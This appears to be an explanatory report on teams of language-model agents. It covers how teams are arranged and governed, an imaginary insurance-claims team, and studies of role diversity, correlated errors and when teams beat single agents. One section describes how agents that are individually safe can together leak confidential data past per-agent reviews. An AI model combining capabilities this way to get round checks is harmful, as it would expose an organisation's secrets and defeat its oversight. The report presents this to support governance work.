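# Teams of language model agents with different roles: performance, governance and failure

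## Agents, roles and governance: the basic terms

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task in many steps using software tools. A multi-agent system consists of two or more such agents that exchange messages or share an environment. Developers usually give the agents different roles. On a software project, one agent might draft a plan, a second write the code and a third check it for mistakes. As in human organisations, the hope is that specialists who check one another will do better work than one generalist.

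Companies also end up with multi-agent systems they didn't plan, when departments automate their work separately and their agents then have to deal with each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new hire and needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up payroll. As of mid-2026, such connections were not yet common in practice. A second report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, draws on consultations with insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that few of them connected agents on purpose (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). The main exception was coding tools, which start extra worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In customer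 service, one agent typically passed a query to a specialist agent and then dropped out, so only one was active at a time.

### The agent loop

An agent repeats three steps. The model plans how to make progress, the agent acts through one of its tools, and the result of that action comes back as new input for the next plan. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as the test of whether something is an agent at all. A program that sends a model one prompt, or a preset series of prompts, fails the test because it cannot change course in response to what happens. (To "plan", in this usage, is to produce text that would count as planning if a person wrote it. The word makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.)

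The model by itself only turns text into text. A layer of software called the harness runs the model in a loop, converting its output into actions and feeding the outcomes back in. The harness can also stop and wait for a person's approval, which is one way developers limit how much an agent does alone. A second layer, the scaffold, supplies particular tools, a memory and access to other services.

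Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the same parts into symbols. Their agent has a reasoning policy Φ (the language model), a set of possible actions (every tool it can call, with every valid setting), an internal memory M and a decision function π that picks the next action from the history so far. If hₜ is the history at step t, one turn of the loop runs:

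- action: aₜ = π(hₜ)
- observation: oₜ = E(aₜ), where E is the environment
- new history: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ with the pair (aₜ, oₜ) added at the end

The first history, h₀, contains only the task. Suppose an agent searches a codebase for "pandas", a data-analysis library, and the search returns five files. The search and its result are added to the history, and the model reads the whole history and produces the next tool call, which might open the first file. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so the harness shortens the history when it exceeds that limit. On a long task, the agent may therefore lose access to its early steps.

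Agents can be counted by their separate histories. Kim and colleagues argue that a model is still one agent when it drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, because everything happens in a single loop with a single history. Two copies of the same program, with the same model and instructions, are two agents if each keeps its own history.

### Five ways to arrange a team

Kim and colleagues define an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, such as a codebase or a set of web pages. C is the communication structure, which specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the agents' outputs are combined, whether a coordinating agent can overrule the others, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the system stops.

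A system with only one agent in A is a single-agent system. If A has more than one agent, different choices of C and Ω produce four standard types of team. In the table, k is the maximum number of loop steps per agent in a round, n is the number of working agents, d is the number of debate rounds, r is the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, and p is the number of rounds of direct exchange between peers.

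| Arrangement | Who communicates with whom | How the answer comes about | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | No one | One agent finishes the task | k |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs together | nk |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | Rounds of debate lead to consensus | dnk |
| Centralised | An orchestrator with each agent | The orchestrator assigns the parts, checks them and combines them | rnk + r |
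| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each agent, plus some links between peers | As in the centralised team, with side exchanges | rnk + r + p |

If each agent takes ten steps, a single agent makes about ten model calls and a team of three independent agents makes about thirty. Two rounds of debate or orchestration raise the team's total to about sixty. A fair comparison has to correct for this difference, and Kim and colleagues did so by giving each team member fewer steps and the single agent more. After this correction, the effect of using a team ranged from a large gain on financial analysis to a large loss on step-by-step planning.

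In the independent arrangement, the aggregator in these experiments joins the agents' outputs together without comparing them, so nothing in the team corrects errors. Many systems that run agents side by side take a majority vote instead, which changes Ω but keeps the same C. Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing the work. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the work. In a debate, communication and coordination are hard to separate, because the agents use the same messages to share findings and to decide what the group does next.

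None of the five forms exactly matches a production line, where each agent hands its output to the next, though production lines are common in business.

### What "diverse roles" can mean

Two teams with "diverse roles" may have very little in common, because the term covers at least four kinds of difference. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent by its configuration: the underlying model, the standing instructions or persona, the decoding strategy (the settings that control, among other things, how much chance enters the choice of each word) and the tools. A team is homogeneous if all its agents share one configuration and heterogeneous otherwise. The paper's main result, that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones, depends on which parts of the configuration vary.

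The easiest way to make agents differ is to give them different instructions. The same model receives several prompts, so one copy acts as a planner and another as a critic, or one as a lawyer and another as an engineer. To isolate the effect of instructions, Yang and colleagues compared teams that drew on the same pool of three small models and differed only in their personas.

Agents can also do the same job by different reasoning methods. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) contains a clear example of each kind of difference described so far. In one set-up, three agents had the same job of judging the emotion in a text and then voting, but their prompts emphasised different things to look for, namely surface cues, context and discourse structure. In the other, the agents had different jobs and worked in sequence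 as an analyst, a critic and a calibrator. Neither set-up restricts the evidence an agent can use, so the differences are matters of emphasis. The study also ran agents with one shared prompt and only random variation between them. This baseline is needed because identical agents sometimes disagree too, and a set of personas has to add something beyond that variation.

Agents can also differ in their underlying models. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) put GPT-5 in a team with three much smaller models from other developers and called the result parametric diversity, after the parameters, or learned numbers, that make up a model. Such a team varies in ability as well as outlook, so a gain may simply come from the strongest member. Additional training raises a similar problem. The emotion study trained three small add-ons to one model, a specialist for each agent. Because this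 training could help even if the specialists did not differ, the study included a control in which the agents shared one add-on.

The last kind is a difference in tools or information, which *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* calls contextual diversity. Each agent in that experiment has its own documents, memories or tools, some of them incomplete or misleading, and does not know what the others have. This kind seems the most substantial of the four, because an agent with a different document can supply a fact that its teammates could not work out by reasoning, which a new persona cannot do. It also raises questions of governance most directly, because an agent's tools and information determine what damage it can do.

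### Governance practices and settings

Governance means the rules, permissions, records and human powers that determine what agents may do and who is accountable for them. Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder once agents interact.

Attribution means establishing which agents caused an outcome and which principal is responsible for it. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Attribution is mostly record-keeping when only one agent is involved, but with several, an investigator may have to piece together a chain of actions from separate logs, and sometimes no single step was faulty.

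Authorisation ensures that every agent acts with a mandate from a principal. Delegation is the new difficulty, because an agent that can start other agents also has to pass on some authority, generally a subset of its own, and someone has to keep track of the new agents until they shut down.

Oversight means keeping agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and step in. More agents produce more actions and messages for those people to review. Evaluation means checking whether the system is fit for its purpose, before launch and for as long as it runs. For a team, this includes testing the agents together.

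Much of this has a counterpart in ordinary management. Firms already limit each employee's permissions, keep audit trails and prevent one person from both requesting and approving a payment. The analogy is imperfect because agents act faster than a supervisor can follow, a flaw in one specification appears in every copy of it, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them.

How far the four practices reach depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

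- Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It can set the rules for all of them and inspect all of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they negotiate themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. Each controls only its own agents. The report compares this to international aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national regulators under a common framework.
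- In open environments no common authority exists. An organisation can restrict its own agents and verify what it can about the others, but it has to start from the assumption that an unknown agent may be hostile. Participants may still adopt common standards voluntarily.

An organisation's setting depends on its choices about deployment, not on how capable its agents are. It can also end up in a different setting by accident. For example, a company that builds a service for human customers may assume that it governs the whole system. If a customer then sends an agent to use the website for them, the company's agents are dealing with an agent that the company does not control and may know nothing about.

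### Safe agents and safe systems

The case for governing the team as well as its members rests on the premise, stated by Reid and colleagues in their 2025 report, that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can post to a public website but cannot open the files. Neither can publish a secret alone, but together they can if the first is able to pass information to the second.

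*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes this pattern as a theorem. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities, two harmless ones and a forbidden one that becomes reachable only when both harmless ones are present. Each agent holds one of the harmless capabilities. A reviewer who checks only what each capability leads to on its own will miss the danger. The paper describes its mathematics as minimal and emphasizes the consequence that approving components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the whole system.

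*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different definition. An agent is safe in isolation if a system containing only that agent is safe on every input. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever all its agents do. The paper shows that safety is not compositional by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe in isolation but unsafe together. It also notes that a team, taken as a whole, is itself a larger agent.

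These proofs show that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe, but not how often this happens in systems people build, which has to be learned from experiments and incident records.

### An example: the claims team

An imaginary insurer, based on Allianz's Project Nemo, will serve as a running example. Allianz launched the project in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Its article *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents with different roles. A planner starts the process, a cyber agent oversees data security, and others check the policy, check the weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises the decisions for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents take less than five minutes. A later Allianz article, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, reports that overall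 processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one. These are the company's own figures.

The imaginary team is smaller, and its rule on payments is looser. It has four agents built on the same language model, and ordinary software moves each claim from one agent to the next in a fixed order.

| Agent | Job | Tools | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
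| Intake | Turn a claim into a structured record | Document reader, policy lookup, messages to the claimant | May create a claim record and ask for missing details; cannot judge the claim |
| Assessor | Decide whether the policy covers the loss and recommend an amount | Claim record, policy terms, past claims, weather and outage data | May write a recommendation with reasons; cannot contact the claimant or pay |
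| Critic | Look for errors in the recommendation | Claim record, original documents, policy terms | May approve the recommendation or return it with objections; cannot change the amount |
| Payment | Pay approved claims | Payment system, account details on the policy | May pay up to $500 to the account on file; cannot change the account or the amount |

A human claims officer decides every claim above $500 and every proposed refusal. The agents have different instructions, tools and information, but share the same underlying model. The insurer governs all four.

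In an ordinary case, a storm cuts the power to a customer's house for twenty hours, and she files a claim for $250 of spoiled food with a photograph and a list. The intake agent reads both and fills in a form with fixed fields: claim number, policy number, date of the incident, amount and supporting documents. The date is missing, so the agent asks her for it and waits for the answer. The assessor then confirms that her policy covers spoiled food, finds the outage in the network's records and recommends payment in full. The critic goes back to the photograph and the list, checks that the items add up to $250 and approves the claim. The payment agent checks that the claim has been approved and that the sum is under its limit, then sends the money.

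Each agent has its own identity in the insurer's systems, and the software logs every message, tool call and result under that identity. A named claims manager is accountable for the whole team. Before launch, the insurer ran all four agents together on old claims with known outcomes. Every week, the claims officer reopens a sample of paid claims and reads the full log for each.

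## What different roles and reasoning styles add

The insurer's critic runs on the same language model as the assessor whose work it checks. If that model misreads a policy clause, both agents may make the same mistake, and the critic's approval then adds nothing. An extra agent improves an answer only if it has information the others lack or tends to make mistakes on different cases. Developers vary roles and reasoning styles in the hope of getting one or the other.

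### Correlated errors

Suppose the insurer replaced its assessor with three, each right on 70% of claims, and let the majority decide whether the policy covers a loss. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 78.4% of claims, because it is wrong only when at least two assessors err on the same claim. If all three err on exactly the same claims, the majority is right on 70%, and the insurer pays for two extra agents without gaining any accuracy.

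Real teams fall somewhere in between, and a standard formula from statistics shows how quickly the benefit drains away. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of N agents' estimates is then only as good as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each estimate has error variance σ², the average of N correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance. For 16 agents with r = 0.6, that number is 16/(1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6.

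Suppose the agents estimate the value of a customer's spoiled food, and each is typically off by $40. The average of sixteen independent estimates would typically be off by $10, but if the agents' errors have a correlation (r) of 0.6, it is off by about $32. Adding more agents of the same kind barely helps, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/r independent agents, or about 1.7. Two agents with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, which is more than any number of agents at 0.6.

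This arithmetic applies to averages of numbers. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how good the agents are and how their errors cluster. When most agents get a type of question wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The figure of 1.6 therefore shows roughly how much is lost, but it can't be used to predict the result of a vote.

Errors overlap even between models from different developers, which limits the benefit of mixing them in a team. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models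 that shared a developer or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

The 60% covers only the questions on which both models failed, so it is not a value of r. It still matters a lot for a checker, because if the insurer moved its critic to another company's model, the critic would catch some of the assessor's mistakes but repeat others, and a repeated mistake would look like independent confirmation. The finding about stronger models also suggests that mixing developers could help less as models improve.

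### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of information theory, with a measure of their own that does not use the averaging formula. Let X be the task, Y the correct answer and Z₁ to Zₙ the outputs of n calls to agents. The entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the task is known, measured in bits. The usable evidence in the agents' outputs is the amount by which they reduce it:

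I(Z₁…Zₙ; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z₁…Zₙ)

If a loss has four equally likely causes, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If half a bit remains after reading what the agents wrote, they supplied 1.5 bits of usable evidence. No team can supply more than the initial uncertainty, H(Y|X), because the remaining uncertainty can't fall below zero. The total is the sum of what each call adds to everything before it, so an agent that only repeats earlier agents adds nothing, even if its answer would have been good on its own.

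Taken literally, this ceiling suits some tasks better than others. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so H(Y|X) is already zero, and the task is difficult because the model has limited ability to work the answer out. But a customer's claim form doesn't establish whether the power failed at her address, so an agent with access to outage records adds evidence in the sense of the definition. The paper's experiments use exam-style questions, which are closer to the maths problem, so for them the theory is better understood as an analogy.

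To explain why copies of an agent stop helping, Yang and colleagues count effective channels, meaning independent sources of relevant information. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way form one channel, and two that take different routes form two. Let K be the number of channels and α the chance that a channel reveals any given piece of the evidence. The share of the original uncertainty that remains is then, on average, at most:

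(1 − α)^K

With α = 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of the uncertainty, two leave 49%, four leave 24% and eight leave about 6%. Most of the reduction comes from the first few channels. If sixteen copies of an agent amount to a single channel, the bound stays at 70%, which is higher than the 49% for two agents that amount to two channels.

These numbers assume that the evidence divides into independent pieces that together settle the answer, that every channel has the same chance of revealing each piece, and that a revealed piece is known for certain. Yang and colleagues call these assumptions idealised. The most doubtful assumption is that a channel can only help or add nothing, because a real agent can also introduce a confident mistake. The result is also a worst-case guarantee, so a team with a better bound may not get better results.

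Calculating K requires knowing the correct answers, so the paper offers a substitute, K*, which needs only the agents' outputs. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, placing similar texts close together. K* measures how many distinct directions the vectors span, from 1 if all the outputs are identical to n if they have nothing in common. It therefore detects any difference between outputs, whether or not the difference is useful.

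### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

The main experiments used three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters each and are small by current standards. Teams of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven tests covering arithmetic, school science, formal logic, medicine and common sense, either voting once or debating for four rounds. Yang and colleagues added diversity in four layers and recorded how many agents it took at each layer to match 16 identical ones.

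| Layer | What differs between agents | Agents needed, voting | Best score, voting | Agents needed, debate | Best score, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| L2 | Personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| L3 | Models | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| L4 | Models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

Two agents with different models and personas outperformed sixteen identical agents, scoring 67.7% against 65.3% with voting and 67.9% against 65.5% with debate. In this comparison, diversity more than made up for having one-eighth as many agents.

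The baseline is fairly low, though. The scores for identical agents are averages over three teams, one per model, so the weaker models lower them. A developer would presumably use the best of the three. The detailed results for the formal logic test allow a comparison with that model, and they are less one-sided. With voting, two diverse agents scored 48.4%, still above the 44.4% scored by sixteen copies of the best model. With debate, the diverse pair scored 38.9%, below the 44.4% scored by the sixteen copies.

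The same results show how much mixing models adds when every agent already has a persona. In debates with four or more agents, the mixed team beat the best single-model team by 4.8 to 14.3 points. In voting, it was ahead by 3 to 4 points at three team sizes and behind by 1 to 2 points at the other two. One question on this test is worth about 0.8 points, so the voting differences amount to one to five questions. Mixing models clearly beat picking one of them at random, but the evidence that it beats picking the best one is weaker, at least for a simple vote.

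### Personas against different models

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of giving agents different personas, such as expert mathematician and careful logician. Every agent in the comparison team had the same default prompt, and both teams used the same mixture of models. The table gives the average score over the seven tests.

| Agents | Voting, same prompt | Voting, personas | Gain | Debate, same prompt | Debate, personas | Gain |
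|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.1% | 72.5% | +4.4 | 64.6% | 67.9% | +3.3 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 75.4% | +5.4 | 66.3% | 72.7% | +6.4 |
| 8 | 72.6% | 78.1% | +5.5 | 71.3% | 75.8% | +4.5 |
| 12 | 72.4% | 78.5% | +6.1 | 70.8% | 77.4% | +6.6 |
| 16 | 73.7% | 78.3% | +4.6 | 70.8% | 76.2% | +5.4 |

The paper's summary row lists larger gains for voting, up to 8.6 points with twelve agents, but these do not match the scores for the individual tests. Results also varied widely around the corrected averages. In two-agent debates, personas raised scores by 24.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and lowered them by 8.7 points on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Debate also scored below voting at every team size in the table, and discussion can reduce the initial differences between agents.

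Personas did much less for teams built on a single model. With personas, these teams' best average score was only about half a point above that of identical agents (first two rows of the four-layer table). Adding personas to a mixture of models raised the best score by 5 to 6 points. So personas seem to help mainly when the agents already differ, although this varies by model. On the formal logic test, personas raised the score of every voting team of Qwen agents by at least 5.6 points but did little for Mistral.

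The measurements of K* suggest a reason. On ARC, a test of school science, personas alone raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 among voting agents and improved accuracy by 0.2 points. Different models alone raised K* only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas made the agents' texts more varied than different models did, but had less effect on the answers. Judging a team by its transcripts can therefore mislead, since a critic told to be sceptical will sound independent whether or not it is.

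Yang and colleagues repeated the formal logic test with two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models. With GPT-4.1 mini, personas raised voting accuracy by about 6 points on average. With GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from between 0 and 6% to between 35 and 55%. Guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, so a score of zero probably means that the plain prompt failed to produce answers in a usable form. The GPT-5 mini result is therefore only weak evidence that diversity helps.

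*Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares personas with a mixture of models. It uses three models of about 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. In the relay, one model writes while software tracks its confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its last 16 tokens (words or parts of words). If confidence drops below a threshold, all three models draft the next 16 tokens. The draft with the highest confidence is added to the text, and the model that wrote it continues. Because some models are usually more confident than others, the software first rescales each model's confidence against that model's past average.

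On 500 questions from MMStar, a test of visual understanding, the mixed relay scored 72.4%. Liu and colleagues then gave a single model three personas: a proponent who suggests an answer, an opponent who attacks it and a mediator who settles the dispute. These persona teams scored 64.8%, 68.0% or 70.2%, depending on the model. The mixed relay answered eleven more questions correctly than the best persona team, but this difference can't be attributed to the models alone, because the persona teams argued while the mixed team worked in relay.

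A second variant is a fairer test. It kept the relay but drew all three drafts from one model, with randomness increased to make them differ. It scored between 63.6% and 68.8%, so the mixed pool led by at least 3.6 points under nearly the same procedure, though the extra randomness may itself have lowered the scores. Personas beat added randomness by a little over a point for each of the three models. Both studies therefore rank different models ahead of personas, and personas slightly ahead of added randomness.

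### Agents that reason differently

Agents can share a model and still use different methods to work through a problem. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this with a simple coordination game. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. They choose at the same time and cannot exchange messages. In the competitive version, a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it, so the agents have to choose different targets. In the cooperative version, both must pick the same target in the same step. Every agent in this comparison ran on the same Qwen model, and each score covers 150 games.

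One method, ReAct, looks at the scene and takes the most useful action. Another, Theory of Mind, predicts the partner's next move and responds to that. In the competitive version, two ReAct agents finished 40.7% of games and two Theory of Mind agents finished 72.7%. A pair with ReAct in the first seat and Theory of Mind in the second finished 97.3%. With the seats swapped, the pair finished only 74.0%, so the result depended on which agent had which role as well as on the difference between their methods.

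Yuan and colleagues paired each of six existing methods with a partner using ReAct or Theory of Mind. In the competitive version, all six did better with a different partner than with a copy of themselves. In the cooperative version, five of them also improved, but ReAct fell from 96.7% with a copy of itself to 88.7% with a partner using Theory of Mind.

If two agents draw their choices independently from the same probability distribution over K targets, the chance that they pick different ones is at most 1 − 1/K, or 7/8 with eight targets. To clear the table in the minimum of four steps, they must pick different targets with eight left, then six, four and two. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Changing the model, prompt or randomness cannot raise this limit as long as both agents share one distribution. Agents with different distributions can exceed it, but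 the chance that they pick the same target is then no greater than the overlap between their distributions. Differences that help agents in a game where they must choose different targets can therefore hurt them in a game where they must choose the same one.

Here, unlike in a vote, the difference between the agents helps only because it lets them divide the work. Neither agent has information that its partner lacks. A role label can achieve the same division more simply. In Yuan and colleagues' method, each agent works out from the shared scene how to divide the work, then takes the part that its label, Leader or Follower, indicates. Two identical agents using this method finished 99.3% of competitive games and all of the cooperative ones.

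The label was essential to this method. With randomness switched off, agents using it finished 0.7% of competitive games when both had the same description and 100% when one was the Leader and the other the Follower. But the label was not enough on its own, since the ReAct agents had the same labels and finished 40.7%. A role helped once the agents reasoned about what it implied for the division of work. The insurer's team does not need this benefit, because ordinary software already decides whose turn it is.

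### Stronger and weaker partners

A weak member can lower a mixed team's accuracy more than its independence raises it. If one assessor is right on 90% of claims and two cheaper ones are each right on 60%, a majority vote of the three is right on only 79%, even if their errors are independent. The insurer would do better to rely on the best assessor alone.

In their game, Yuan and colleagues paired an agent running a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with one running either Google's Gemma-4-26B or a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also tested each model paired with itself. The scores are averages over competitive, cooperative and mixed games.

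| Method | Two large Qwen | Two Gemma | Large Qwen and Gemma | Two small Qwen | Large and small Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64.7% | 64.7% | 68.2% | 44.7% | 52.4% |
| Focal (picks the option that stands out) | 46.4% | 50.2% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| CFD (rejects choices based on an arbitrary convention) | 53.3% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Theory of Mind | 71.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% | 50.0% | 66.2% |
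| ProAgent (infers the partner's intentions) | 58.4% | 75.1% | 79.3% | 47.1% | 58.2% |
| HypMinds (tests hypotheses about the partner) | 58.4% | 84.9% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 61.6% |

Four of the six methods scored higher with one Qwen agent and one Gemma agent than with two agents of either model. HypMinds, however, scored ten points higher with two Gemma agents than with the mixed pair. Replacing one of two large models with the small Qwen model did not significantly improve any method, and it lowered the scores of ReAct and CFD by 12 and 11 points.

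These results come from a coordination game, and mixing models may affect question answering differently. Still, they fit with the relay study, in which mixing worked and the three models scored similarly on MMStar when each answered alone (65.9%, 66.7% and 67.2%). The evidence favours mixing models that are about equally good. A fair test of a mixed team also has to compare it with a team made up only of copies of its strongest member. The averages behind the claim about two and sixteen agents do not make that comparison.

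### Several perspectives inside one model

A single agent may already contain some of the variety that developers seek from a team. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these chains often resemble a conversation among people who disagree. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including close relatives of the two. Another language model then judged the texts.

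After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart's to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In one chemistry problem, the judge distinguished five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical verifier that kept rechecking assumptions and a specialist in recalling similar reactions. The counterpart worked through the problem in a single voice and got it wrong.

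The number of voices in a text is a model's judgement. To check that judgement, the study gave the model transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the actual numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

To test whether conversation-like text helps reasoning or is only a by-product of it, Kim, Lai and colleagues also intervened inside a model. In a small version of DeepSeek-R1, they located a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on number puzzles. One puzzle, for example, was to use arithmetic to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy over 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to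 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, and such habits account for roughly a fifth of the improvement, according to the study's statistical model.

In a further experiment, the study rewarded models only for correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and switch perspectives, although they were not rewarded for dialogue. If training for accuracy already produces this behaviour, a planner and a critic made from one reasoning model may partly repeat what the model would have done alone, while adding coordination overhead. The persona gains measured by Yang and colleagues came mostly from small models without this training, so personas may help a reasoning model less than those results suggest.

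However, an internal debate cannot supply a missing fact, because all its voices draw on the same documents. If the assessor did not have the outage records, a sceptical voice in its chain of thought could raise doubts about whether the power failed but could not resolve them.

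## When a team outperforms a single agent

Choosing between a team and a single agent often means deciding whether to add another agent or give the existing one more information. If an insurer's assessor agent lacks the outage records, for example, the insurer can add an agent that reads them and reports back, or give the records to the assessor. Several agents can search different sources at once and check each other's work, but each reads only part of the material and passes on what it learns in messages that leave things out.

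### What messages lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe this loss with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would have in front of it, and M the messages that a team's agents write after reading C. Because M is made from C, the data processing inequality guarantees that the messages contain no more information about the answer than the original material:

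I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

An agent that holds C could write all the team's messages itself and then do whatever the team's last agent does with them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

The guarantee assumes that the single agent makes full use of C, but language models often overlook parts of a long or messy text. Tran and Kiela tested whether this gives teams an advantage on questions that require four linked facts. They replaced some of the tokens in the material with random ones, then compared a single agent with a team working in sequence. The single agent did better with 30% of the tokens replaced, and the team did clearly better with 70% replaced. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent did better throughout. These results come from one model, but they suggest that cluttered material is a weak reason to use a team.

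The inequality does not cover cases where no single agent can hold all the material, because it is too long or because access rules forbid it. Agents must then pool what they know, which they can do very badly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a choice between four candidates. Every copy saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of the six clues that favoured the right one. After a debate, the team was right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One copy with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. Only 6% of cases had every agent mention all of its private clues. Dividing the evidence created this problem, though a stronger model would probably share more.

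### 260 configurations

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off across 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They tested the single agent and the four types of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. They gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools.

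The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how two of the teams compared with it.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
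| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The team columns give relative changes. On PlanCraft, −70% means the success rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. On financial analysis, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. Decentralised teams did best on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and large losses.

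Records of individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move six blocks of diorite into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the rest, which was the only work needed. In financial analysis, one agent on a team could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks in turn and covered each thinly.

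The contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft comes from how much each step depends on the one before. Difficulty alone does not explain it, since the two score 0.41 and 0.42 on the study's own complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

Kim and colleagues report matching single agents and teams on reasoning tokens as well as steps, but their efficiency figures are inconsistent with equal token use. Single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the study as matched on steps only. If teams did use more tokens, their losses on planning are even stronger evidence against them, but some of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

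### The 45% level

The study's best-known result is that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the 260 results that predicts a configuration's success rate from features of the model, the task and the team. Let P be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

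0.040 − 0.236 × P

The effect is zero when P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The formula predicts that adding agents helps below that rate and hurts above it. Intuitively, coordination adds overhead to every task, while an agent that already does well has fewer failures for teammates to fix.

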